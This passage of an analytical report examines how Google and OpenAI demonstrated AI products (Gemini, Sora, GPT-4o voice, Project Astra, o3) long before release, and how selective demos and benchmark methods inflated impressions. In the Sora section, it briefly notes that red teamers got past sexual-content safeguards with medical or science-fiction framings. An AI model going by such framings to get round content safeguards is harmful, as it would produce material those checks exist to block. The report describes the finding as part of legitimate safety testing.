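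Some of the criticism came from inside Google. The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023) cites reports that employees joked about the video and that one thought it made impressive results look unrealistically easy to achieve. Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told Bloomberg that the duck-drawing demonstration was still research and not part of any Google product.

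Within about a week, a YouTuber had built a similar demonstration that responded to live video, according to Tom's Guide's *YouTuber recreates 'faked' Google Gemini video*. It used OpenAI's GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. This supports Vinyals's point that developers could build such a product around a model of this kind. But it also suggests that Gemini was less far ahead than many viewers had assumed, since a competitor's model already on the market could do much the same thing.

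The Gemini video is good evidence that the model could produce answers like these at least once, with suitable pictures and prompts. It provides little evidence of how often Gemini would succeed, because Google chose which attempts to show, and no reliable evidence of speed. To judge the model's ability from such a demonstration, viewers would need the exact inputs, the number of failed attempts and the unedited response times. Google later let visitors to its developer conference try Project Astra, an assistant that took in speech and live video together, as Google's *I tried 8 of our newest AI products and updates* describes.

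### Gemini Ultra: 64 days

Google announced Gemini in three sizes, which became available at different times. Gemini Nano, the smallest, ran on Google's Pixel 8 Pro phone. Gemini Pro, the middle size, was available in Bard from launch day, in English and in more than 170 countries and territories, but not yet in Europe. According to Hsiao (2023), in *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini*, it would accept only text prompts at first, so anyone who went straight from the video to Bard couldn't try what they had just seen. DailyAI gave Bard the toy-car question with a picture and got a wrong answer, but because of the text-only limit, this may not have tested Gemini's vision.

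Developers and business customers got Gemini Pro through the API on 13 December, seven days after the announcement. Ultra was to follow "early next year". Pichai and Hassabis (2023) wrote in *Introducing Gemini* that Google was still completing safety checks on Ultra and refining it with human feedback, and that selected customers, developers and safety experts would get access first.

On 8 February 2024, Google released Ultra in Gemini Advanced, a paid version of its chatbot, which it renamed from Bard to Gemini that day. The subscription cost $19.99 a month after a free trial and was available in English in more than 150 countries and territories, according to *Bard becomes Gemini* (Hsiao, 2024). The release came 64 days after the 6 December announcement.

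Google thus kept its promise to release Ultra "early next year", although the phrase was vague enough to make that easy. In February, users of the new mobile app could type, talk or add a picture, but Hsiao listed "expanded multimodal capabilities" among the features still to come. Ultra's gap of 64 days is therefore accurate for the model but too short for the live conversation in the video that had made it famous.

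### The comparison with GPT-4

Google also used test scores to present Ultra as better than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model. The most prominent was 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from mathematics to law. Google said Ultra was the first model to beat human experts, whose score the exam's creators put at 89.8%. The technical report gave GPT-4's 86.4% as the previous best result.

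The two models took the exam under different conditions. GPT-4's 86.4% came from "5-shot" prompting, in which a model sees five example questions with their answers before each new question. For Ultra's 90.04%, Google used a method labelled "CoT@32", where CoT stands for chain of thought. Ultra answered each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the attempts agreed on an answer, Google counted that answer, and otherwise it counted the one Ultra gave without written reasoning. Google had set the required level of agreement using a separate set of questions.

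The technical report has scores for both models under both methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot for both | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 points |
| CoT@32 for both | 90.04% | 87.29% | +2.75 points |
| Headline comparison: CoT@32 for Ultra, 5-shot for GPT-4 | 90.04% | 86.4% | +3.64 points |

GPT-4 led under the older method and Ultra under the new one, by almost the same margin. The new method raised Ultra's score by 6.3 points and GPT-4's by only 0.9, so Ultra gained more from reasoning at length. But the method used a lot of computation to answer a multiple-choice question, and people using a chatbot would not normally get the benefit of 32 attempts.

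As with the video, Google disclosed the details to readers who looked further. Pichai and Hassabis mentioned a "new benchmark approach" in the announcement, and the technical report included the less flattering scores. The Decoder still called the presentation misleading, and thought Ultra and GPT-4 were probably about equal. Customers couldn't yet use Ultra, and *Google’s Multimodal Challenger*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said OpenAI already offered GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model than GPT-4.

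### Whom the video served

Google said the video was for developers, but they had the least use for the edited version. They needed to know what to send to the model and how long it would take to answer, and the editing removed that information. Many would have found it out for themselves once the API opened a week later. Some were angry, and TheWrap quotes one user of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who wrote "I was fooled". Chen's post was much more useful to developers.

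Investors reacted better, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 5.3% on 7 December, adding more than $87 billion to its market value, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Rallies as Gemini Release Eases Fears Over AI Position* (2023). TheWrap suggested that investors had "bought in" to the marketing, but they were also reacting to the test scores, the upgrade to Bard and Gemini's release after reports of a delay. Olson's findings were already public that day, so the rise is weak evidence that the video misled investors.

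Business customers are another plausible audience. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then taken him back. Olson cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google used the turmoil to try to win over OpenAI's corporate customers. Olson also thought Google had "almost certainly" timed the launch to take advantage of the turmoil. A company reconsidering its contract with OpenAI might well have waited two months for Ultra, especially after seeing it hold a fluent conversation in the video.

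The video probably helped Google most with people who would judge Gemini without testing it, such as investors, executives and the general public. They were the least likely to read a developer post, and Pichai had recommended the video to them as the best introduction to the model. But no published internal document shows that Google intended this effect, and a marketing team that only wanted a livelier video might have made the same cuts.

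### The advertising inquiry

The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry, later opened an inquiry into the video during routine monitoring. It asked whether the video accurately showed how, and how quickly, Gemini responded to voice and video prompts.

Google agreed not to post the video on other channels and to unlist it, so it would no longer appear in search results. People could still watch it alongside the blog post explaining how Google made it. The division announced the outcome on 12 September 2024 in BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024).

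The division did not review the claims on their merits, so it never found the video misleading, a finding it later made about some of Apple's advertising for AI features. For compliance purposes, though, it said it would treat the claims as if it had recommended that Google stop making them. According to Kelley Drye, the division was not concerned that people who saw the video together with the post would be misled. Google had published both on the same day, so the remedy mainly moved the explanation to where viewers would see it. By the time of the announcement, the video had been public for 281 days and Ultra had been on sale for 217 days.

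## Products shown before they could be offered: Sora, GPT-4o voice and Project Astra

In 2024 OpenAI and Google demonstrated three working products that they were not ready to offer to the public. OpenAI showed Sora, a model that makes videos from written descriptions, on 15 February, and a faster, more natural voice for ChatGPT on 13 May. Google showed Project Astra, an assistant that talks about what a phone's camera shows, on 14 May. These demonstrations were closer to the real products than the Gemini video had been, but most people had to wait four to eleven months to use what they had seen. OpenAI gave several reasons for its delays, but neither company said much about why it announced the products when it did.

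### Sora: 298 days

OpenAI introduced Sora with a web page of sample videos, including mammoths walking through snow and a woman on a neon-lit street in Tokyo. The model could make clips up to a minute long, but OpenAI gave no release date. According to Axios' *OpenAI joins race to make videos from text prompts* (2024), a spokesperson stressed that the company did not plan to make Sora broadly available any time soon, because it was still addressing misinformation, hateful content, bias and the labelling of AI-generated videos. Outside OpenAI, only some artists, designers and filmmakers had access, along with red teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful results so that its developer can prevent them.

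OpenAI said in *Creating video from text* that it was showing Sora early to get outside feedback and to let the public see which abilities AI would soon have. It could have gathered feedback without a public announcement, so the second reason better explains why it made one.

OpenAI said that Sora had generated every video on the page without modification. The page also included some failures, such as a plastic chair that changes shape while archaeologists dig it up. But OpenAI published no test scores or comparisons with earlier video models, according to *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

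Sam Altman also invited people on the social network X to suggest videos, and spent the day posting results. Business Insider lists requests for a monkey playing chess in a park and for golden retrievers recording a podcast on a mountain. This was better evidence than prepared clips, because OpenAI had not picked the subjects in advance. But Altman still decided which requests to answer. Viewers also couldn't see how many attempts a video took or how long Sora needed to make it, and the generation time turned out to be a serious problem.

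### The same day as Gemini 1.5

On 15 February Google also announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that could take in much longer documents and videos than its predecessors. Sora followed a few hours later and got much of the attention. *OpenAI announces a new video model*, in the Superhuman newsletter, said OpenAI had stolen Google's thunder and had a habit of doing so. *OpenAI’s Sora for video, Gemini 1.5's infinite context*, in the Interconnects newsletter, attributed the timing to one of those days in AI when "everything happens at once". People had also discovered an unannounced model from the French company Mistral that day.

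OpenAI must have spent more than a few hours preparing the announcement, because it had dozens of finished videos, a technical report and a group of testers. It could have prepared all of this earlier and waited for a good moment, or brought the announcement forward after hearing about Google's plans. The two companies may also have picked the same Thursday by chance. No employee's account or internal document has shown which of these happened, so the timing is the only evidence that Google's launch set the date of Sora's announcement.

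### What held Sora back

In March 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told The Wall Street Journal that Sora would be available by the end of the year. The Verge Today's *Openai sora video ai model leak artist protest* (2024) quotes her as adding that OpenAI would not release anything it didn't feel confident about "when it comes to how it might affect global elections or other issues". At the end of October Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, answered questions about the delay on Reddit. He said that OpenAI needed to perfect the model, get safety and impersonation right, and "scale compute" (find enough computing capacity), according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Sora was leaked in protest over allegations of ‘art washing’* (2024).

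Of these, computing capacity probably mattered most. Digital Trends cites a report in the technology publication The Information that the February model took ten minutes to make a one-minute clip. At that speed, each customer would have tied up expensive chips for long periods. OpenAI therefore built and released a different version, Sora Turbo. Even then, OpenAI wrote in *Sora is here* (2024) that it was "still working to make the technology affordable for everyone". By the day after the release, it had closed new sign-ups because of high demand. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s Sora* reported that they had reopened by 16 December.

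Safety work also took some of the time. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes red teaming from September to December that covered more than 15,000 generated videos. Testers found, for instance, that prompts with a medical or science-fiction setting could get past the safeguards against sexual content, and OpenAI added protections. An earlier round, at the start of 2024, had used a model without the safeguards intended for the finished product. The product and its safeguards were therefore ready for outside testing only about seven months after the announcement, so safety testing of the product itself can't account for the whole wait.

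OpenAI still had not solved the problem of impersonation when it released Sora, so it let only a small group of early testers upload pictures of people. If impersonation had been the only obstacle, OpenAI could have released Sora sooner with the same restriction.

Quality is the least convincing explanation for the delay, because OpenAI released Sora with many of its faults. The company acknowledged that the December version often produced unrealistic physics and struggled with complex actions over long durations. In the first test that software developer Simon Willison published in *Sora* (2024), a pelican riding a bicycle suddenly turned into one riding the other way. The maximum video length had also fallen from a minute to 20 seconds.

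OpenAI may also have delayed Sora because of the US presidential election. It released Sora 34 days after the vote on 5 November, and a video generator released in the summer might have caused a scandal during the campaign. That would be a sensible reason to wait, but the only evidence for it is the release date and Murati's remark about elections.

### Video tools that customers could use first

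While OpenAI worked on Sora, several smaller companies released video models. Luma's Dream Machine and Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, both came out in June 2024, though Kling was at first available only in China. Runway opened its Gen-3 Alpha model to paying customers around the beginning of July, and MiniMax, another Chinese company, released its model at the end of the summer. VentureBeat later described these rivals as impressive.

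On the day OpenAI announced Sora, Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, responded "Game on". His reply shows that the announcement did not discourage Runway, but not that Runway released its own model any sooner. Customers also had little reason to wait for Sora, since they could subscribe to a rival's tool for a month and then cancel.

Meta showed Movie Gen in October but did not release it. In November, Digital Trends wrote that Sora was falling behind Movie Gen and Kling and said both had reached the market, counting Meta's announcement as a release.

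### The testers' leak

On 26 November 2024, thirteen days before Sora's release, a group of testers who called themselves Sora PR Puppets gave the public access to the model through a page on Hugging Face, where anyone could type a prompt and get a clip of up to ten seconds. The page used the testers' access to send prompts to OpenAI's computers. *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) explained that the group did not obtain the model's code or weights. The page stayed up for about three hours before someone revoked its access, and OpenAI then suspended access for all early users.

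In an open letter, the group complained that hundreds of artists were testing Sora without pay for a company worth $150 billion. A few would have their films screened after a competition, which the group considered very little in return for the publicity OpenAI received. It also said OpenAI had to approve every clip before a tester could share it, and that the programme seemed to be "less about creative expression and critique, and more about PR and advertisement". More than 600 artists signed the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists*. Since only about 300 had been offered access, many signatories were probably supporters who had never used Sora.

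OpenAI replied that artists took part voluntarily, had no obligation to give feedback, and had helped it decide which features and safeguards to work on first. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), OpenAI also said that testers only had to use the tool responsibly and not share confidential details. OpenAI answered the complaint about unpaid work better than the one about publicity.

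OpenAI does seem to have run a real test. According to the system card, over 300 users made more than 500,000 requests in nine months, or roughly 1,700 each. Because artists found the visible watermark a nuisance, OpenAI let paying users download videos without it, but kept hidden data that identifies a video as Sora's. But if OpenAI also approved every clip, as the letter claimed, the company had screened almost everything the public saw of Sora between February and November. The programme could therefore be useful for both testing and advertising, and people judging Sora from the shared clips could not know what OpenAI had left out.

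Tibor Blaho, an AI developer who examined the code of the page used in the leak, concluded that it was probably running the faster "turbo" variant. If he was right, OpenAI had that model working by late November.

### Release in December 2024, closure in April 2026

OpenAI released Sora on 9 December, three weeks before Murati's promised deadline, as part of a run of daily announcements nicknamed "shipmas". Adults who subscribed to ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, or Pro, at $200, could use Sora at no extra cost. Plus subscribers could make up to 50 low-resolution videos a month. People in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) could not use Sora until the end of February 2025, just over a year after OpenAI announced it.

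The 298-day gap is for Sora as a product. OpenAI never publicly released the specific model it showed in February, so that model's own gap is censored. Developers could not use Sora through OpenAI's API until 6 October 2025 (TechInformed, 2026), 599 days after the original announcement, and they then got Sora 2, a newer model.

OpenAI released Sora 2 with a social app in September 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but that downloads had fallen 45% by January. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. The app and website shut on 26 April, 503 days after Sora's first release, and OpenAI scheduled the API to close on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

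Computing capacity was again the main reason for the closure. The app cost OpenAI about a million dollars a day, and its users had fallen from around a million to around 500,000, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. OpenAI wanted the chips for coding tools, business products and AI agents, where it faced growing competition from Anthropic. Altman said that he loved Sora but that OpenAI needed to "concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies, in a statement quoted in Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) linked the closure to OpenAI's possible stock market listing and noted that the company would not offer video generation in ChatGPT either.

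OpenAI seems to have decided late to close Sora, as it had added features to the API on 12 March and a video editor to the app on 19 March, five days before it announced the closure. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to license more than 200 characters for AI videos, but the two companies dropped the deal before any money changed hands. OpenAI kept the Sora research team, which now works on models that simulate the physical world, mainly for robotics.

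### GPT-4o voice: 134 days

On 13 May 2024 Murati presented GPT-4o, a model that could handle text, images and speech, in a 26-minute live broadcast. ChatGPT could already talk, but it did so by transcribing the user's speech, writing an answer and having another program read it aloud. GPT-4o took in and produced sound directly. It could answer almost immediately, stop when interrupted, change its tone and sing.

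OpenAI began giving users the text and image abilities of GPT-4o the day it announced the model. It said the new voice feature, which most of the audience remembered, would follow "in the coming weeks", first as an alpha for some Plus subscribers.

On 25 June OpenAI postponed the alpha, planned for late June, because it needed another month. It now expected all Plus subscribers to have the voice mode in the fall. VentureBeat reproduced the statement, in which OpenAI said it was teaching the model to detect and refuse certain content, improving the user experience, and preparing its infrastructure to serve millions of people with real-time responses. TechRadar's *ChatGPT fans are furious as OpenAI delays rollout of next-gen Voice Mode* (2024) compared the new schedule with the promise made in May.

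OpenAI started the alpha on 30 July, 78 days after the demonstration. On 24 September it began to give the voice to all Plus and Team customers, although those in the EU and Britain had to wait until October. General availability for paying customers therefore began 134 days after the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) reported that developers could build the same kind of speech into their own programs from 1 October.

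The safety, technical and capacity problems in the June statement are hard to separate because live conversation makes all of them worse. Sora's users have to wait for a video anyway, and OpenAI uses some of that time to check the request and the result for forbidden content. Live speech has no such pause, so the checks have to run while the model is talking, and enough chips have to be free at that moment for everyone in a conversation. A company can make people wait for a video when it is busy, but a ten-second pause in a voice conversation would remove most of what made the demonstration impressive. OpenAI did not say which problem took longest to solve.

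The product also changed before it reached customers. In May the assistant sang on request, but OpenAI then restricted singing. On 31 October its executives said they were working to loosen the limits, according to a user's summary of *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024), a question-and-answer session.

OpenAI took even longer to release GPT-4o's camera mode. In May, presenters had shown the model reading a handwritten equation through a phone's camera and talking someone through the solution. In June, OpenAI said the postponement of the voice alpha would not affect the new video and screen-sharing features, according to OODA Loop. At the end of October, the camera mode was still in development and had no release date. OpenAI began releasing it to paying customers on 12 December, 213 days after the demonstration.

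### Why 13 May

Google had announced in March that I/O, its annual developer conference, would begin on 14 May. On the day of OpenAI's broadcast, Fortune (2024) noted that it came one day before the conference. The next morning, Palazzolo and Huang wrote in *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’* that OpenAI might have managed to "steal some thunder" from Google. At that stage, the evidence about OpenAI's timing was no better than it had been for Sora.

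In October 2024, Kahn, Goldman and Hays reported in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled* that, according to people familiar with the launch, OpenAI knew Google would present many new AI features at I/O and hint at a model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's. These sources said OpenAI badly wanted to draw attention away from Google and avoid the impression that its rival was pulling ahead, so it scheduled the GPT-4o launch for the day before I/O. They also said the safety teams got nine days to assess the model and asked Murati for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but this time she said the date could not change.

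OpenAI denied this and said only its safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. The sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances against a company that many safety researchers had recently left. But Kahn and colleagues had confirmed the timeline with several people, and The Wall Street Journal had already reported parts of it. The detail about Murati is also hard to reconcile with the denial, because if readiness had set the date, a request for more time to finish the safety work should have been able to move it.

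Google's conference therefore probably determined when OpenAI presented GPT-4o. The sources did not say that the conference was also why OpenAI showed the voice before it could offer it. That would be a natural result, though, because a company trying to outshine a rival on a fixed date will want to show its most striking feature, even if it is unfinished. The later wait has ordinary explanations, and nothing suggests that OpenAI held back a finished voice.

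### The Sky voice

The voice in the May presentation was called Sky, and it had been available in ChatGPT's older voice mode since September 2023. Many people thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who voices an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. Altman encouraged the comparison by posting the single word "her" on the day of the presentation.

About a week later OpenAI withdrew Sky. Johansson then said in a statement that Altman had asked her in 2023 to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined. She said he contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration, but OpenAI went ahead with it before they could speak. Altman responded that Sky was another actress's natural voice, that OpenAI had cast this actress before approaching Johansson, and that it had never meant Sky to sound like Johansson. OpenAI could have cast the other actress first and still approached Johansson later,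 but we don't know from this whether it liked Sky partly because of the resemblance.

Because of the dispute, subscribers never got the new voice mode with the voice the audience had heard. When the alpha opened in July, it had four other voices, all recorded by paid actors, and OpenAI had built filters to stop the model from speaking in any others. These filters would have been necessary even without Johansson's complaint, because a model that generates sound directly can in principle imitate anyone. OpenAI did not mention Sky among its reasons for the delay in June. Replacing one preset voice with another would not have taken months, but the public attention may well have made the company more careful about imitation.

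### Project Astra and Gemini Live

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, introduced Project Astra on the first day of I/O. In the demonstration video, a woman walks around an office with her phone's camera on and asks about what it sees. She asks whether Astra remembers where she left her glasses, and it tells her. Google DeepMind said on its 2024 *Project Astra* page that the video was filmed in real time in two continuous takes, one with a phone and one with prototype glasses. This answered the main complaints about the Gemini video from five months before. Viewers could trust the speed and knew that nobody had selected still frames for the model, although they couldn't tell how many takes Google had tried.

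Some visitors to the conference could test Astra in four-minute sessions. TechRadar's *What is Project Astra?* (2024) describes equipment that did not look particularly portable and staff who were careful to call it a prototype.

Google never gave a release date for Astra as a whole, as VentureBeat noted at the time. VentureBeat explained that some of Astra's abilities would instead reach customers through Gemini Live, a feature of the Gemini app that lets people hold a spoken conversation with the chatbot. 9to5Google (2024) reported that subscribers to Gemini Advanced, the paid plan, would get Gemini Live "in the coming months" and be able to use their cameras with it later that year. Fortune (2024) also reported that Astra's technology would come to the Gemini app before the end of that year.

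Google kept its promise about voice by launching Gemini Live on 13 August 2024 for paying subscribers with Android phones set to English, and made it free on Android in September. But this version had no camera input, the ability that had distinguished Astra from other voice assistants. Google missed its date for the camera feature, which reached the first paying users, along with screen sharing, around the end of March 2025. On 16 April, Google began offering both features free to everyone with the Gemini app on Android. iPhone users got them in May, a year after the demonstration.

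| Step | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 13 May 2024 | 14 May 2024 |
| Voice for all eligible paying users | 24 September 2024 (134 days) | 13 August 2024 (91 days) |
| Live camera, general rollout | 12 December 2024 (213 days) | 16 April 2025 (337 days) |

The voice products are an order reversal, meaning that the rival announced first became available second. OpenAI demonstrated its voice product a day before Google but offered it to all its paying customers six weeks after Google. OpenAI was first to both announce and release the camera feature. The reversal in voice shows which company reached paying customers first, but it is weak evidence of which was ahead technically, because the two products were not equally good and Google's was at first limited to Android and English.

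The reasons for Google's delay are less clear than OpenAI's, because Google published nothing comparable to the June statement. The equipment at I/O suggests that the technology still needed a good deal of work before it could run on ordinary phones. A live camera also sends the model a stream of images throughout the conversation, which must have made capacity a concern. The choice of date is easier to explain, because Google presents new products at I/O every year and had set the conference date long before OpenAI's broadcast.

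Astra remained a research project after parts of it reached the Gemini app. Pierce (2025) reports in *Google’s ‘universal AI assistant’ prototype can now do stuff for you* that in May 2025 only a small group of testers could use Astra itself, and that Google had no plan to open it to others soon. Greg Wayne, a research director at Google DeepMind, compared it to a concept car, which is built to try out ideas rather than to be sold. Google moves the features that work into Gemini and other products.

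On a later version of its *Project Astra* page, Google DeepMind says it has already added screen sharing and video understanding to Gemini Live. It describes the remaining abilities, including starting conversations unprompted, as research towards a universal assistant. It also says it is working to bring Astra's abilities to Search and to glasses like the pair in the first video. Because Google has released Astra features under other names, the gap for Gemini Live's camera is 337 days, while the gap for the complete assistant shown in May 2024 is censored, meaning that no release has yet been recorded.

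## Results announced from models nobody outside could use: o3 and later cases

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented a model called o3 mainly through its test scores, whereas people had been able to watch Sora and Project Astra at work. It released a model under that name four months later, but the scores had come from a different system. AI companies have since published results, mostly in mathematics, from internal models that have no product name or release date.

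### o3: 117 days

o3 is a reasoning model, which means that it works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI presented it on the last day of a series of twelve daily announcements, in a broadcast called "Early evals for OpenAI o3". Before the broadcast began, Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, guessed from the title that there would be no new model to try. That was correct.

OpenAI's charts showed o3 scoring 96.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Its predecessor, o1, had scored 83.3% and 78.0%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs a reasoning test called ARC-AGI, then joined the broadcast to announce that o3 had set a record on the test. The foundation had measured that result itself, so an outside tester had confirmed at least one of the scores.

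VentureBeat noted that the announcement came a day after Google let the public try its own reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. OpenAI had started its series two weeks earlier, so Google's launch can't have determined the date, though it may have affected what OpenAI chose to show. Altman explained that it would be "fun" to end the series by going from one frontier model to the next.

Outsiders could get access only by applying to do safety research. According to *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI asked applicants to design new tests of dangerous abilities or to demonstrate how the models could cause serious harm, and closed applications on 10 January 2025. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) ruled out any other use. The terms mentioned only o3-mini by name, a smaller model announced in the same broadcast as o3.

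Altman said that o3-mini would launch around the end of January and the full o3 "shortly after that". OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January. Waters (2025) reported in *OpenAI to Unify AI Models with GPT-5 Launch* that OpenAI's Kevin Weil still expected to launch o3 in February or March. But on 12 February Altman wrote on X, "We will no longer ship o3 as a standalone model" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI would instead build o3's technology into GPT-5, because customers found the company's long list of models confusing.

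Anyone counting gaps that day would have had to record o3's as censored. On 4 April, however, Altman announced a "change of plans". OpenAI would release o3 after all, along with a newer small model, o4-mini, and GPT-5 would come a few months later. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'* (2025) quotes his reasons, which were that OpenAI had found it harder than expected to integrate everything smoothly, thought it could make GPT-5 much better, and wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand.

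OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, 117 days after presenting it. For 51 of those days, the company did not plan to sell o3 as a separate product. Much of the gap therefore reflects a change in product strategy, and its length alone can't show how much technical work remained in December.

Subscribers to the Plus, Pro and Team plans and developers got o3 on the first day, though some developers had to verify their organisation first. OpenAI (2025) said business and university customers would get it a week later. Users on the free plan got only o4-mini. o3-pro, a version with longer reasoning, followed on 10 June, 172 days after the December broadcast.

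### The scores before and after release

| Test | Presented in December 2024 | Released model, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle; 87.5% with 1,024 | 41% at the low setting; 53% at medium |
| FrontierMath | just over 25% | about 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% | 83.3% |

The largest drop was on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the foundation's test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but language models had done badly. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), scores had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o.

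The foundation tested the December model on 100 unpublished puzzles, at two levels of computing that OpenAI specified. The model made 6 attempts at each puzzle at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher. The higher level used about 172 times as much computing and raised the score by just under 12 percentage points. The foundation later used the price of o3-pro to estimate the cost at $26 per puzzle for the lower level and $4,560 for the higher. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle to solve the puzzles.

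In April the foundation tested the released model on the same kind of puzzle at low, medium and high settings, which control how deeply the model reasons. In December, "low" and "high" had referred to the number of samples, so the shared "low" label doesn't make December's 75.7% comparable with April's 41%. The fairest simple comparison for the December score is probably April's 53% at medium, the highest April score that the foundation considered reliable.

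At the medium setting, o3 returned answers to 93 of the 100 puzzles, and the foundation counted the other seven as wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would still have been 60%. Random variation on 100 puzzles could explain several percentage points of the drop from 75.7%, but not most of it.

At the high setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 puzzles and got 82% of them right. The model had tended to finish the easier puzzles first, so this score is not directly comparable to the similar December scores. If the missing answers counted as wrong, the score would be about 30%. The foundation left the high-setting result off its leaderboard and warned readers not to report it as a measure of the model's ability.

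ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists several differences between the two systems that OpenAI confirmed. The released o3 was a different model, which OpenAI had tuned for conversation and use in products. It could take in images, while the December version handled only text. Customers also could not get as much computing per question as the December tests had used. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that the released model was smaller and had a different architecture.

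OpenAI had also trained the December version on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, but did not train the released one directly on the test's data. Developers are allowed to use the training puzzles, and the 100 test puzzles were separate, but practice on puzzles of the same type may well have helped. The foundation had not tested a version of the December model without that practice, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the practice from that of the larger model or the extra computing.

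### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems written to test AI, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had solved less than 2% of them, so OpenAI's figure of just over 25% was one of the most impressive in the broadcast. On 18 April 2025, two days after the release, Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, published a score of about 10% for the version of o3 available to customers.

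Crouse (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI's o3* that both the model and the problem set had changed since December. In Epoch AI's results, the full o3 also scored lower than o3-mini, a smaller model that had been on sale since January.

OpenAI's higher figure may also have depended on how it ran the model. According to Elliot Glazer, who worked on FrontierMath at Epoch AI, OpenAI gave two scores in each of its announcements of o3 and o3-mini, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. He didn't know what produced the higher scores, but suggested extra computing power, access to software tools or a majority vote among many answers. He was fairly sure that the public couldn't get such performance from o3-mini. If the same was true of o3, Epoch AI's 10% roughly matched OpenAI's lower score, and the higher score, which most people remembered, came from a way of running the model that OpenAI did not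 sell.

In January 2025, it also came to light that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and could see their solutions. Epoch AI was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. It had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, which it got shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was paying for the work.

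None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but nobody outside the company could check in December because they couldn't give the model new problems. The low April score doesn't settle the question either, since it came from a different model.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of the test to address errors in 42% of the problems, as described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The 25% and 10% scores are therefore not precise measures of how many such problems the two models could solve.

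### What the 117 days measure

The gap for o3 runs from the presentation of one system in December to the release of another in April. OpenAI never released the December system, so that system's own gap has no end date and is censored, as is the gap for the Sora model of February 2024. The April system had abilities that OpenAI had not shown in December, such as searching the web and reasoning about pictures. Its own gap was close to zero, because customers got it on the day OpenAI first presented it.

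A gap of 117 days is correct for a list of product names, but it would be misleading in a study of how long customers wait for a given level of ability. After 117 days, customers still did not have a model that matched the December results on these tests.

The released o3 wasn't simply worse than the previewed model. Its GPQA Diamond score was only 4.4 points lower, based on Beebom's figure, and OpenAI expected it to be both smarter and cheaper than o1 for most real uses. Voice of Nigeria's *OpenAI to Launch o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Amid Strategy Shift* (2025) quotes Altman, who wrote before the release that OpenAI had been able to "really improve on what we previewed for o3". A cheaper model that can use tools may be worth more to a business than one that solves more grid puzzles at thousands of dollars each. But a customer who had put off buying another product because of the December scores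 would have been waiting for a model OpenAI didn't sell.

OpenAI was fairly open about the status of the December results. It called them "early evals", and its page about the twelve days describes the last one as an "o3 preview". The ARC Prize Foundation published the number of samples and the cost. The confusion came later, when OpenAI gave the released model the same name and people kept quoting the old scores.

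### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

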